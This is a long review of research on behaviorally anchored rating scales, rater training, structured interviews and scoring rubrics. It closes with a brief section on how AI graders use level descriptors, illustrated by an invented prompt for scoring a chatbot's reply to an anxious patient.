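It is hard to find a standard for checking the accuracy of ratings in real jobs. The National Research Council cites a 1984 search by Heneman that covered more than 50 years of research and found only 23 studies comparing supervisors' ratings with results that don't depend on anyone's judgment, such as output. The average correlation was 0.27 after statistical corrections, with a 90% interval from −0.07 to 0.61. It was often unclear whether the ratings and the results concerned the same aspect of the job, so a low correlation may mean that the supervisors were wrong, or only that they were rating something else.

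In a 1978 laboratory study, Borman recorded performances by managers and recruiting interviewers on video and had experts score them. Ratings made with anchored scales correlated 0.69 with the experts' scores for managers and 0.64 for recruiters, which he considered higher than the figures from most workplaces. These results show that people can rate fairly accurately with carefully made anchored scales under good conditions. They don't show how much the anchors contributed, because both correlations are for anchored scales only. Correlation also doesn't measure elevation, which is whether raters scored too high or too low overall.

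Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, compared the accuracy of ratings made with anchored scales and behavioral observation scales, but also did not include a plain scale.

Byerly tested whether more anchors make ratings more accurate. Participants recruited at a university and on a crowdsourcing platform watched lectures by six professors and rated them on five-point scales with examples at either all five points or only three. She compared their ratings with experts' ratings and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two scales. In 2020, Iseral compared five anchors with three for rating job interviews. Five anchors reduced over- and under-rating but didn't improve Iseral's other measures of accuracy. These results suggest that leaving a few points without examples does little harm to accuracy, which should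 reassure developers who can't find a good example of a middling performance. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a developer removed all the examples.

Stronger evidence that written examples can improve accuracy comes from the frame-of-reference scale, which Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues tested in 2012. Each dimension on this scale has a definition and a description of effective and ineffective behavior. Under "problem solving", for instance, an effective manager gathers relevant information, while an ineffective one decides too early. The rater then scores several short items from 1 to 5. Unlike anchors, the examples explain the dimension as a whole and aren't tied to particular points on the scale.

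Gorman reports that 151 undergraduates in a laboratory study rated more accurately with this form than raters in the control condition did, and that the form also separated the dimensions more clearly in a field study of 321 executives. Gorman helped devise the format, so independent replication would strengthen the case. The results suggest that examples can help raters understand what to judge, even when the examples don't show how good a 3 or a 5 is.

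Other rating formats have improved accuracy. Gorman cites a 2001 study by Borman and colleagues in which computer adaptive scales, which choose each new question based on the rater's earlier answers, gave more reliable and more accurate ratings than either anchored or graphic scales. He also cites a 1997 study by Wagner and Goffin, which found that raters were more accurate when they compared people with one another than when they scored each person separately. Adding examples to a numbered scale may simply be a smaller change than asking the rater a different kind of question.

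### What the reviewers concluded

Later writers cite an early review of anchored scales, published by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis in 1975, for the view that format has little effect on reliability or validity. As Byerly summarizes the review, Schwab and his colleagues valued having people who know the job choose the scales' content and wording. They also saw a drawback in retranslation and the standard deviation rule, which discard so many incidents that a rater may struggle to place what they saw among the few examples left. Relaxing the rules would keep more incidents but let ambiguous ones onto the form.

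The most influential review was Landy and Farr's in 1980. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. They concluded that changing the format had done very little to improve ratings, and called for a moratorium on format research. They wanted psychologists to study how raters take in and remember information about people instead. According to the National Research Council, however, they reported that the number of categories did affect reliability, which fell with fewer than three or more than nine, and that going beyond five brought no gain.

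Researchers largely followed their advice, and work on formats became scarce. Gorman reports that Landy himself lifted the moratorium in 2009.

Jacobs, Kafry and Zedeck also reviewed anchored scales in 1980, and Kingstrom and Bass reviewed the comparisons again in 1981. In 1991 the National Research Council, citing the 1980 review among others, reported a consensus that format has very little effect on the quality of ratings "as long as the dimensions to be rated and the scale anchors are clearly ...". This implies that once a form explains clearly what to judge and what the scores mean, changing the layout or the type of anchor brings little further improvement. It doesn't imply that a scale running from "poor" to "excellent" under a one-word title is as good as a carefully anchored one, because such a scale doesn't meet the condition.

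The council also cautioned that in some studies, researchers had used the Smith-Kendall procedure to produce the dimensions for both forms and then removed the examples from one. Landy and Farr remarked in 1983 that such studies compare only ways of presenting the same material.

This comparison suits someone who already has well-defined dimensions and wants to know if examples are worth adding. For someone deciding whether to go through the whole procedure, it is unfair to anchored scales, because the plain form has benefited from interviews and retranslation that an ordinary plain form would not have had. Burnaska and Hollmann's results suggest that this matters, since the gains they saw came with the dimensions.

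Gorman's more basic objection is that the case against format research rested almost entirely on leniency, halo and similar faults, which he considers poor indicators of the quality of ratings. If he is right, the reviewers had no good grounds for concluding that format doesn't matter. *Performance appraisal and performance management* (DeNisi and Murphy, 2017), a review of 100 years of research, treats scale formats and the criteria for evaluating ratings as separate subjects. But in the comparisons of the 1970s, conclusions about format always depended partly on the criteria used.

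The objection also applies to results that favor anchors. Campbell and colleagues found less halo and leniency with anchored scales, but this is no better as evidence of accuracy than Borman and Vallon's finding of more leniency. Without such results, the remaining evidence is the criterion correlations from the technicians, which slightly favored global ratings, and a few laboratory studies, most of which had no plain scale to compare against.

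### Finding no difference and showing that there is none

A study may find no difference because the two forms are equally good or because it had too few raters to detect one. Most of the comparisons above were small. Burnaska and Hollmann had 30 raters, and Borman and Dunnette had 23.

Suppose that anchors improve some measure by 0.3 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between the two forms across raters. If 23 raters each use both forms, a standard test at the 5% level will detect the improvement a little more than one time in four. Ten studies of that size would produce about three significant results. A reviewer who counted the significant results would probably conclude that anchors rarely help, even though the improvement is real in all ten studies. Landy and Farr's review was narrative, so it didn't combine the effects from many small studies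 into a single estimate.

Correlations are just as uncertain in small samples. If ratings of 74 people correlate at 0.30 with a criterion, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.49. With 145 people, it runs from 0.14 to 0.44. At these sample sizes, a format that raised the true correlation by 0.05 or 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

To show that two forms are equivalent, a researcher first has to decide how small a difference would be unimportant, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the limit is 0.2 standard deviations in either direction and each rater uses both forms, the number of raters needed is roughly

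(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 214.

The two numbers in brackets are normal-distribution values for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the forms equivalent and an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the forms are equal. The resulting number of raters is about nine times what Borman and Dunnette had.

Small studies can still rule out large effects. With 23 raters, an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations would be statistically significant about 95% of the time, so if anchors reduced leniency or halo by that much, researchers would have seen it repeatedly. But they could have missed a large improvement in accuracy, because they rarely compared anchored and plain scales against a standard.

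## Why did anchors help so little, and how can they bias a rater?

Anchors probably made little difference because most raters already had an opinion of the person before they looked at the form. It is also hard to match a year of varied behavior to a few short examples. The design of the experiments may also explain the small difference, since the plain scales often had the same carefully chosen dimensions as the anchored ones, and researchers often left out parts of Smith and Kendall's procedure. Anchors can also bias a rater. If an example happens to match one untypical thing that a person did, it can pull the score toward it.

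### The rater's impression comes first

Two years before Landy and Farr's review, Atkin and Conlon (1978) recommended studying how raters process information in *Behaviorally anchored rating scales*. Feldman proposed a model of this in 1981. As Pulakos describes it, a rater has to notice relevant behavior, store it in memory, recall it when the rating is due and combine what they recall into a judgment. People store what they see by fitting it into existing categories, such as "caring nurse", which then influence what they notice and remember.

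Pulakos cites a 1977 experiment by Cohen in which people watched a video of a woman doing everyday things. Some had heard that she was a waitress and others that she was a librarian. Their memory was more accurate for details that fitted her supposed job than for details that didn't.

If raters work like this, an anchored form given to them at the end of the year comes too late to change what they noticed. A head nurse who thinks of a colleague as "very good, not quite the best" would give her a 6 on a plain scale. On an anchored scale, the head nurse may look for the place that feels like a 6 and pay little attention to the examples. The two forms would then produce nearly the same ratings, which is roughly what the comparisons found.

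Raters asked about behavior instead of quality may still rely on their general impression. Murphy, Martin and Garcia tested this in *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?*, in which 91 undergraduates rated videotaped lectures across two experiments. The researchers used data from the first experiment to build a behavioral observation scale for clarity and speaking style. In the second, students rated lectures on this scale and on a graphic scale, either immediately or after a delay.

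The students' reports of how often they saw each behavior correlated more strongly with their general judgments when they had to rely more on memory. If they had been reporting what they saw, forgetting should have made their reports less precise and weakened the correlation. The researchers concluded that the observation scale measured judgments much like those about traits. According to Pulakos, a rater likely reasons that Joe is a good leader, so he must often have done the things on the list.

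Ratings in real workplaces also seem to depend heavily on general impressions. *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of two popular forms on which bosses, colleagues and subordinates rate the same manager. Such forms usually list several behaviors for each dimension, yet on average the dimensions explained only 7% of the variance in the ratings.

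A general impression may still be a useful guide, however. *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986) reports on two groups of undergraduates, 46 and 36 people, who watched four videotaped lecturers and rated two immediately and two from memory the next day. The next-day ratings showed more halo but were more accurate. The researchers suggested that an impression can preserve much of the valid information while irrelevant details fade. If so, anchors have less to correct than their designers assumed, and drawing a rater's attention back to single incidents could make a rating worse.

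Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* found that the delays it tested had few strong effects on ratings.

If the form comes too late, teaching raters its standards before they watch anyone should help. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) tested this with 144 students, who rated videos of managers talking to a problem subordinate. One group discussed what behavior deserved a 7, a 5 or a 2, then practiced on two videos and learned the correct ratings. Another memorized a list of behaviors and practiced counting them. A control group spent the same hour and a half on a role-playing exercise.

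Among the students who used anchored scales, those who had discussed the standards were the most accurate, followed by those who had practiced counting. The control group was the least accurate, although it had the same examples on its forms. Among the students who used observation scales, only practice in counting helped.

Pulakos argued that the form alone isn't enough because people keep using familiar categories unless something persuades them that these are inadequate, and most raters in an organization had no part in developing the new ones. The experiment is consistent with this, but it didn't include a plain scale, and the discussion of standards might have improved ratings on one just as much.

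### Matching a year's work to one example

Even a rater who takes the anchors seriously may be unable to find the right one. In an invented example, a head nurse remembers ten occasions when a nurse dealt with a crying patient, and each matches an anchor on the scale for handling distressed patients.

| What the nurse did | Times | Score of the matching anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Found out that the patient feared the anesthetic and fetched the anesthetist | 1 | 7 |
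| Asked what was wrong and told the doctor | 5 | 5 |
| Said that the doctor would come soon and went back to the ward round | 3 | 3 |
| Said that others on the ward were worse off | 1 | 1 |

The most common score is 5, but the average is 4.2, which rounds to 4, a point with no anchor. A rater could also argue for a 3 or less, because a nurse shouldn't belittle a crying patient even once. The instruction to choose what the nurse "could be expected to" do doesn't resolve which score to pick, since she has done all four things and might do any of them again.

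Two head nurses with identical memories of this nurse could therefore differ by two points even if both read the form correctly. They would have the same problem with a plain scale, because they would still have to combine the same ten occasions into one rating. Anchors don't solve it because each one shows how to rate a single incident, but not how to weigh several together.

In other cases, no anchor matches what the rater saw. If a nurse rearranged the shifts so that frightened patients would see the same face every morning, the head nurse has to judge in general terms how good that was, as she would on a scale without anchors.

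Raters can also take the examples too literally. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1989 observation by Hauenstein and Foti that raters treat anchors as concrete standards to match, although each is meant as one example among many possible behaviors. A head nurse who reads the form this way might not give a 7 to the nurse who rearranged the shifts, because that nurse never fetched an anesthetist.

### How an example can pull the score toward it

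The opposite mistake is to give a score because one example matches, even though the behavior was atypical. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, tested whether raters do this. They had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on scales with examples of either good or bad performance. The lecturer had done the things in the examples, but they weren't representative of the whole lecture. Half the participants read the scales before watching, and half only afterward.

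The ratings moved toward the unrepresentative examples. Participants whose scales described good moments gave higher ratings than those whose scales described bad ones.

This could change the rating of the nurse above. Suppose one form has only the anesthetist example and another has only the remark about other patients, and that the head nurse gives the matching incident a fifth of the weight in her judgment and the nurse's average of 4.2 the rest. The first form leads to 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.76, and the second to 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.56. Rounded, the nurse would get a 5 on the first form and a 4 on the second. The one-fifth is an invented figure, but any extra weight on the matching incident produces a gap in the same direction.

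Murphy and Constans investigated how the bias arises by varying when people read the scale. An anchor could direct a viewer's attention, so that someone who has read about a lecturer losing his place watches for it. If so, the bias should be larger among people who read the scale before watching. It wasn't significantly larger, so Murphy and Constans concluded that the anchors probably affected what people recalled rather than what they observed.

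This conclusion is only probable, because the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. If each of the four combinations of scale and reading order had 45 people, and each person contributed one score, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in bias between the two reading orders only if that difference was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. People who read the scale first may still have watched a little differently.

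The result also doesn't show whether the examples changed people's memories or only their judgments. A participant might remember the lecture accurately but give a low rating because the lecturer lost his place and the form puts "loses his place" at 2. A researcher could test this by asking some people to list what they remember before they see the form and others after they see it.

Later information can influence ratings made from memory. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched an average lecture followed by two good or two poor ones. When they rated the lectures after a delay, their ratings of the average lecture moved toward the quality of the later ones. Reading an example after a lecture could have a similar effect, though an example contains much less information than two more lectures.

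In Murphy and Constans's experiment, a scale that people saw only after the lecture still changed their ratings, which complicates the view that a form seen after the observation has no effect. The scale came too late to improve their observation, but it could still influence the number they chose.

Murphy and Pardaffy (1989), in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, tested whether the bias spreads from one scale to ratings on other dimensions. In two studies, they changed the anchors on one of the scales from the earlier experiment and looked at ratings on other dimensions, some closely related to it and some less so. Neither study found any sign that the bias spread. This makes it less likely that the anchors work by changing the rater's overall impression of the lecturer, since that should have affected ratings on the related dimensions too.

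Murphy and Pardaffy concluded that the bias would not substantially affect ratings in organizations. That is reasonable for an overall score. If an unrepresentative anchor shifts the score on one of ten dimensions by 0.6 points, the average moves by only 0.06. But the person's feedback on that dimension would still be off by 0.6 points. The errors could also add up in the overall score if several dimensions had anchors that matched the person's unusual behavior and most of that behavior was bad.

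Retranslation can't prevent this, because the judges can't know whether an example will be typical of everyone the scale is later used to rate. A close match is also more likely than it may seem, because the examples usually come from the workplace where the scale is used. If a supervisor reported an incident that a nurse handled badly during development of the scale, that nurse may later be rated on a form that describes the incident.

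### Describing people and judging their value

Anchors may also suit some uses of ratings better than others. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* (Cambon and Steiner, 2015) applies a theory by Beauvois and Dubois that distinguishes descriptive from evaluative knowledge about people. Descriptive knowledge is about what a person does, while evaluative knowledge is about what the person is good for, as shown by how others act toward them. For the trait "honest", a descriptive statement is "someone who always admits his own mistakes", and an evaluative one is "someone people go to for an objective opinion".

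In two experiments, participants watched videos of seven people in appraisal interviews and rated them on descriptive statements, evaluative statements or traits. The evaluative statements separated the seven people most clearly. They also gave the best differential elevation, Cronbach's measure of how accurately a rater places people's overall scores relative to one another. The descriptive statements produced the largest differences between one person's scores on different dimensions.

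Cambon and Steiner liken descriptive statements to the examples on anchored scales, and evaluative statements to graphic scales. If the likeness is close enough, a hospital should prefer anchored scales for telling nurses what to improve and graphic scales for deciding whom to promote. This would fit Borman and Vallon's finding that supervisors distinguished better between nurses on the simpler scale. It could also explain some of the inconsistency in the comparisons, because graphic scales would tend to do better in studies that measured differences between people, and anchored scales in studies that measured halo.

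The evidence for this is indirect, because the descriptive statements were not anchors with scores attached and the people in the videos talked about their work instead of doing it. Larger differences between a person's scores are also useful only if they are correct.

### Plain scales with the same dimensions

Many of the plain scales in the comparisons, including the one Borman and Dunnette's naval officers used, had the same dimensions as the anchored scales. If the main benefit comes from choosing and defining the dimensions, both kinds of scale had that benefit.

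People who help to build a scale may also apply what they learned when they use the plain form. A head nurse who has spent several meetings discussing what counts as handling distress still remembers those discussions when the form has no examples. An experiment in which such raters use both forms would then underestimate how much the examples help a newcomer.

If the dimensions produced most of the benefit, forms with different dimensions should have done clearly worse. Burnaska and Hollmann's results on leniency give this some support. But Borman and Dunnette's comparison included scales for personality traits, and the effect of format was still small.

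The shared dimensions therefore explain why removing the anchors mattered little, but they don't explain why the whole procedure did only slightly better than a list of traits. In both comparisons, the benefit seems to have been small, at least for leniency, halo and agreement. The procedure could still have improved accuracy, which neither study measured.

### Scales that researchers did not use as designed

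Other formats outperformed anchored scales in some comparisons, including one by Bernardin, Alvares and Cranny in 1976 and one by DeCotiis in 1977. In 1981, Bernardin and Smith defended the method, which Smith had devised with Kendall. According to Pulakos, they argued that many of the studies hadn't followed the original way of developing and scoring the scales, and that this might explain the poor results.

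The reply fits some studies well. Borman and Vallon's supervisors, for example, had not helped write their anchored scale, a step that is supposed to make the wording familiar. Laboratory studies also depart from the method, because their raters cannot collect observations over months as a supervisor could. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had 123 students rate videotaped performances of five to nine minutes and found that no format was consistently the most accurate.

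Smith and Kendall had asked raters to keep notes of such observations, which could reduce several of the problems above. A head nurse with ten notes about the nurse and her crying patients would rely less on her general impression. She could also see that the remark about other patients was one incident in ten, even if the form included it as an example.

But the reply shows only that the critics may have tested a weaker version of the method, not that the full version works better. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare raters who keep notes on an anchored scale with raters who keep notes and then use a plain scale, and check both groups' ratings against a standard. Without the second group, any improvement could come from the notes alone.

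The reply also barely answers the complaint that anchored scales are impractical. If they need locally written examples and regular notes from every supervisor to outperform a plain scale, many organizations will use the weaker version the critics tested.

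## Where have anchors been worth their cost?

Anchors, which are written examples of good and bad work, have helped mainly in rater training and structured job interviews. In training, people practice on recorded performances and learn what score each one deserved. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer can score each answer as soon as the candidate gives it. In both settings, the evidence is stronger for the whole procedure than for the anchors alone. There is little evidence that anchored forms give employees clearer goals or make appraisal more acceptable to them than plain forms do.

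### Frame-of-reference training

Early rater training mostly warned people against leniency and halo. It reduced both, but Pulakos cites five studies in which it barely affected accuracy. This makes sense, because a head nurse who has learned to avoid halo will give more varied scores even to a nurse who really is equally good at everything.

According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative. It teaches raters a shared standard for each dimension. Hoffman and colleagues used a version based on Pulakos's, which takes about 45 minutes.

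1. The trainer hands out the rating form and reads the definition of each dimension aloud.
2. The trainer describes behavior that illustrates different levels of performance on each dimension.
3. The trainees watch a recorded performance and rate it.
4. The group compares everyone's ratings on a blackboard and discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the correct score for each dimension and explains it.

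Suppose the recording shows a nurse who asks a crying patient what is wrong and goes to tell the doctor. One trainee gives her a 7 for kindness, and another gives her a 3 for leaving the patient alone. The trainer explains that the experts gave a 5, because she found out what the problem was but left someone else to solve it. An anchored form contains much the same information as the second step, but raters who misread the form get no correction from it.

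Two meta-analyses cover this research. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training into four kinds and examined the effects on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

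The size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores. A correlation isn't affected by leniency, so a hospital that compares scores with a fixed pass mark may not see as large a benefit.

It is less clear which of the five steps produces the benefit. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the components separately, with a more demanding control group than earlier studies used. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them any more accurate. If this holds generally, an organization with a limited budget should fund scored practice cases before explanations of the standards.

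Another experiment suggests that training does more than provide practice. The researchers tested 58 students twice before the training and once after it, to separate its effect from that of repeated testing. The training still helped, although its materials were more general than usual and therefore took less work to prepare.

But training doesn't always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying with four different tools, and the training had no significant effect. With only about two dozen surgeons in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. Experienced surgeons may also already agree on what a good knot looks like, and so have little to learn from the training.

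### How much did training improve anchored ratings?

Pulakos's 1984 experiment measured the size of the improvement. Students rated videos of managers after one of two kinds of training or no training. Each row below covers 24 students, who rated six managers on five dimensions with a seven-point anchored scale. Pulakos compared their ratings with the average scores of 14 experts who had studied the scripts. The distances and agreement figures come from her report, and the exact matches from her dissertation.

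| Training | Average distance from the experts' score | Exact matches | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of standards, with practice | 0.89 | 39% | 0.70 |
| Memorizing and counting behaviors, with practice | 1.17 | 28% | 0.62 |
| None | 1.36 | 24% | 0.50 |

Discussing the standards reduced the average error by about a third, a large gain for an hour and a half of training. The trained students still matched the experts' rounded score only about two times in five, compared with one time in seven for scores chosen at random.

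The anchors on the form were evidently not enough for the untrained students, and another comparison in the dissertation supports this. To avoid favoring either the anchored scale or the behavioral observation scale, Pulakos compared the ratings with experts' placements of the managers on a separate 24-point scale. Of the six combinations of scale and training, the anchored scale with matching training had the highest average correlation with the experts' placements, about 0.83, and the anchored scale without training had the lowest, about 0.74. The observation scale's correlation was about 0.76 without training and 0.81 with training in counting.

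The results behind these averages varied a good deal. Neither format was consistently better across the five dimensions, and on resolving conflict the observation scale was better regardless of training. Pulakos also warned that the comparison covers only the order in which raters placed the managers. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect that an anchored form used without training will produce better ratings than an observation form.

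Training did not improve the correlation with the experts' scores on one dimension, establishing rapport. Pulakos suspected that its definition was less concrete than the others and that its anchors were more abstract. An anchor like "is friendly and puts the subordinate at ease" is little help to a trainer, because two raters can agree on the wording and still disagree about the manager they are rating.

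The conditions also favored training. All eight videos showed a manager talking to the same problem subordinate, and the students practiced on two of them before rating the other six. They rated each manager right after watching a performance of five to nine minutes. Pulakos doubted that the results would carry over to ratings covering six months or a year. She thought they were more relevant to job interviews and to assessment centers, where assessors watch candidates do exercises and usually rate them soon afterward.

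### Printing the training on the form

Training every rater is expensive, especially when several colleagues and subordinates rate each manager. Hoffman and colleagues tested a frame-of-reference scale, which is meant to provide the benefit of training through the rating form itself. Its printed examples explain each dimension but aren't tied to scores.

In the laboratory, they randomly assigned 151 students to this form, to a standard form with frame-of-reference training, or to the standard form with a video about appraisal. The students then watched and rated two managers, one fairly effective and one fairly ineffective. All the forms had the same definitions, behavior checklists and scale labels, and differed only in the printed examples. Better-defined dimensions therefore can't explain the result, though they might explain the results of many 1970s comparisons.

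The table gives each improvement over the control group in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Measure of accuracy | Examples on the form | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation (overall level of the scores) | 0.3* | 0.7* |
| Differential elevation (differences between people) | 0.2 | 0.5* |
| Stereotype accuracy (differences between dimensions) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
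| Differential accuracy (each person's strengths and weaknesses) | 0.4* | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.8* | 0.7* |

The last row corresponds to average correlations of about 0.77 in the group given examples, 0.73 in the group given training, and 0.55 in the control group. This is some of the best evidence that written examples can improve ratings, but it doesn't show whether assigning each example to a score would help further.

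Hoffman and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the form and the training, but this doesn't show that they are equivalent. With about 50 students in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference on any one measure only if the difference was about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. Training was significantly better on elevation.

The students had also just heard a trainer read the examples aloud, and they rated each manager immediately. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that training may work better when time passes between the observation and the rating. When only one person does the rating, they recommended that organizations with enough money choose training until there is more research on the new form.

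Their field study is less convincing. It compared two groups of managers in an executive degree program. Bosses and subordinates rated 131 managers on the old form in 2004 and 2005, and raters used the new form for 190 managers over the next three years. On the seven dimensions that the forms shared, the share of variance due to the dimensions rose from 19% to 31%, and the average correlation between dimensions fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

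However, the field study compared different people in different years. The redesign added both examples and definitions to the form, so the study can't separate their effects. The study also had no standard for judging the accuracy of the ratings.

The form does take little work to develop. Three members of the team independently wrote definitions and examples of effective and ineffective behavior, drawing on the management literature and on scoring guides from an assessment center. They then compared drafts and kept the examples that raters could observe and that would apply to most managers, without needing a new job analysis. If the laboratory results hold elsewhere, even a modest improvement could justify this amount of work, whereas Smith and Kendall's procedure would have to produce a much larger one.

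### Structured job interviews

In a structured interview, the employer decides in advance what to ask and usually how to score the answers. A hospital might ask every candidate what they would do if a patient started crying an hour before an operation. The interviewer's form has benchmark answers beside some of the scores. For a 5, the candidate would find out what the patient feared and fetch someone who could deal with it. For a 3, the candidate would tell the patient that nerves are normal and let the doctor know. For a 1, the candidate would leave the patient alone and carry on with the preparations.

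This removes several difficulties that raters have with a yearly appraisal. The interviewer scores one answer instead of a year of mixed behavior, and can do so before forgetting it. The benchmark describes the same situation as the answer, so the interviewer has nothing to predict. The interviewer also usually doesn't have to work with a rejected candidate afterward, which removes one reason for leniency.

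The hospital also spreads the effort of writing anchors over many scores. Three benchmark answers for each of six questions come to 18 short texts, which it uses for 1,200 scores if 200 people apply. AI graders work under similar conditions, since they often score many answers to the same question and have each full answer available.

Structured interviews were the strongest predictors of job performance in a 2022 re-analysis by Sackett and his colleagues, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 111 studies in which Conway, Jako and Goodman found an average reliability of 0.59 for highly structured individual interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones.

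But anchors are only one part of a structured interview. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) describe 15 possible components, including asking everyone the same questions, rating each answer separately, taking notes and training the interviewers. The 104 interviews they examined, from publications between 1997 and 2010, had about six of these components on average, and 66% used anchored scales. When a structured interview outperforms an informal chat, any of its components may be the reason.

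*Asking applicants what they would do versus what they did do* (Taylor and Small, 2002), a meta-analysis, comes closer to isolating the effect of anchors. It covers situational questions, which ask what a candidate would do, like the one about the crying patient, and past-behavior questions, which ask what the candidate did. For past-behavior questions, the average agreement between interviewers was 0.77 in studies with anchored scales and 0.73 in studies without. For situational questions with anchored scales, it was 0.79.

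A rise from 0.73 to 0.77 has little practical effect by itself. Random disagreement between interviewers weakens the correlation between interview scores and later job performance, known as the interview's validity. In the standard formula, validity is proportional to the square root of reliability. If an interview without anchors has a validity of 0.30, the improvement would raise it to

0.30 × √(0.77/0.73) ≈ 0.31.

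By the same formula, increasing reliability from that of an unstructured interview to that of a highly structured one would raise 0.30 to about 0.38. Even the small gain might not come from the anchors, because the comparison is between different studies, and employers who write benchmark answers may also choose better questions or train their interviewers more thoroughly.

Anchors could still increase validity in a way that reliability doesn't measure, by getting interviewers to reward the answers that good employees would give. They could also reduce validity if, for example, the hospital's benchmark for a 5 describes something that good nurses don't do, because interviewers will then agree closely on their scores and hire the wrong people.

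In Taylor and Small's best-known validity figures, studies with anchored scales averaged 0.63 for past-behavior questions and 0.47 for situational ones. Both groups used anchors, so the gap reflects the type of question and doesn't show whether anchors improve validity. Levashina and colleagues report that the averages across all of Taylor and Small's studies, without statistical corrections, were only 0.31 and 0.25.

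Taylor and Small explain the gap by what each question can reveal. A candidate who describes the ideal response to a crying patient shows that they know what to do, while one who describes having done it also shows that they were willing to make the effort on an ordinary working day. Even with good benchmark answers, the interviewer can only score what the question brings out.

The type of question also affects how to write the benchmarks. Levashina and colleagues distinguish situational questions that pose a dilemma, which are meant to reveal what the candidate intends to do, from questions that test job knowledge. For a dilemma, the top benchmark can describe a single appropriate action. For a knowledge question, they suggest reserving the top scores for candidates who also explain why they would take that action and what the alternatives would involve. If the top benchmark for a knowledge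 question describes only the action, a candidate who guesses it will get full marks.

Interviewers can still form a general impression of a candidate before hearing any answers. Levashina and colleagues point out that small talk at the start of an interview, which is unrelated to the job, may be enough to create one. Interviewers at least have the benchmark answers before they hear the candidate's, but Pulakos still expected them to need training to use the benchmarks properly.

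### Goals, feedback and acceptance

An anchored form might be worth having even if it doesn't make ratings more accurate, because it could show employees what better performance looks like or make them more willing to accept a low score. Some earlier findings suggest such benefits, though they reflect the views of people who wrote or filled in the forms. Campbell's store managers felt that building their scales had taught them what mattered in the job, and Dickinson and Zellinger's raters preferred anchored scales to mixed standard scales for giving feedback.

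In one study, raters scored 96 police officers on plain graphic scales, anchored scales or behavioral observation scales. The officers were most satisfied with the appraisal, and thought best of the resulting goals, when the raters had used observation scales. Experts also judged those goals the most specific and the easiest to observe.

The researchers had not expected the plain scales to do well. On these outcomes, though, the plain scales were generally as good as the observation scales, and they were at least as good as the anchored scales. An organization that chose anchored scales to make goals clearer would therefore have gained nothing from the extra work.

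Observation scales give clearer feedback than anchored ones. A nurse who scores 2 out of 5 on "asks crying patients what is wrong" can tell from the item what to do more often. If she scores 3 on an anchored scale, the anchor for a 5 describes one thing that a better nurse could be expected to do, in a situation she may never face. Hoffman and colleagues report a suggestion that people like anchored scales less because they mistake the examples for requirements. This doesn't explain why plain scales did so well. Perhaps the supervisor's conversation with the officer mattered more than the form.

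Raters seem to like having examples. When Hoffman and colleagues introduced their new form, 87% of raters agreed that the definitions and examples helped them. The old form had neither, so the researchers could not ask its users the same question.

Placing each example at a particular score may also have a legal benefit. Hoffman and colleagues were unsure whether a form with only general examples of good and bad performance would withstand legal scrutiny. A company that expects employees to challenge their ratings in court might prefer anchored scales, even if it expects no gain in accuracy.

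### Rubrics for student work

Teachers and examiners use scoring rubrics much as interviewers use benchmark answers. Many students do the same assignment, and the scorer has the finished work at hand. In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic (scoring each dimension separately) and their descriptions are specific to the topic. Exemplars or scorer training also helped.

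This fits the evidence from the workplace. An essay already scored 4 gives teachers a more concrete point of comparison for the next essay than the phrase "develops the argument well" does, and training lets them check whether they are comparing correctly.

Jonsson and Svingby did not find that using a rubric by itself makes judgments valid. For example, two teachers scoring "use of evidence" may agree on every essay because both only count the quotations.

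## How do AI graders use level descriptors?

An AI grader gets the level descriptors in its prompt, along with the text to score. Most of these rubrics describe each score in general terms, and few include examples of real work. They look much like anchored appraisal forms, but rubric writers usually skip the steps Smith and Kendall used to test their anchors.

### The standard prompt

In this invented example, a hospital wants to score a chatbot's replies to frightened patients.

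| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Reply to a patient who writes, the night before an operation, that she can't stop crying |
| Response | "Lots of people feel nervous before surgery. You're in good hands, so try to get some sleep." |
| Reference answer (optional) | A reply by an experienced nurse that deserves a 5 |
| Criterion | Does the reply deal with the patient's distress? |
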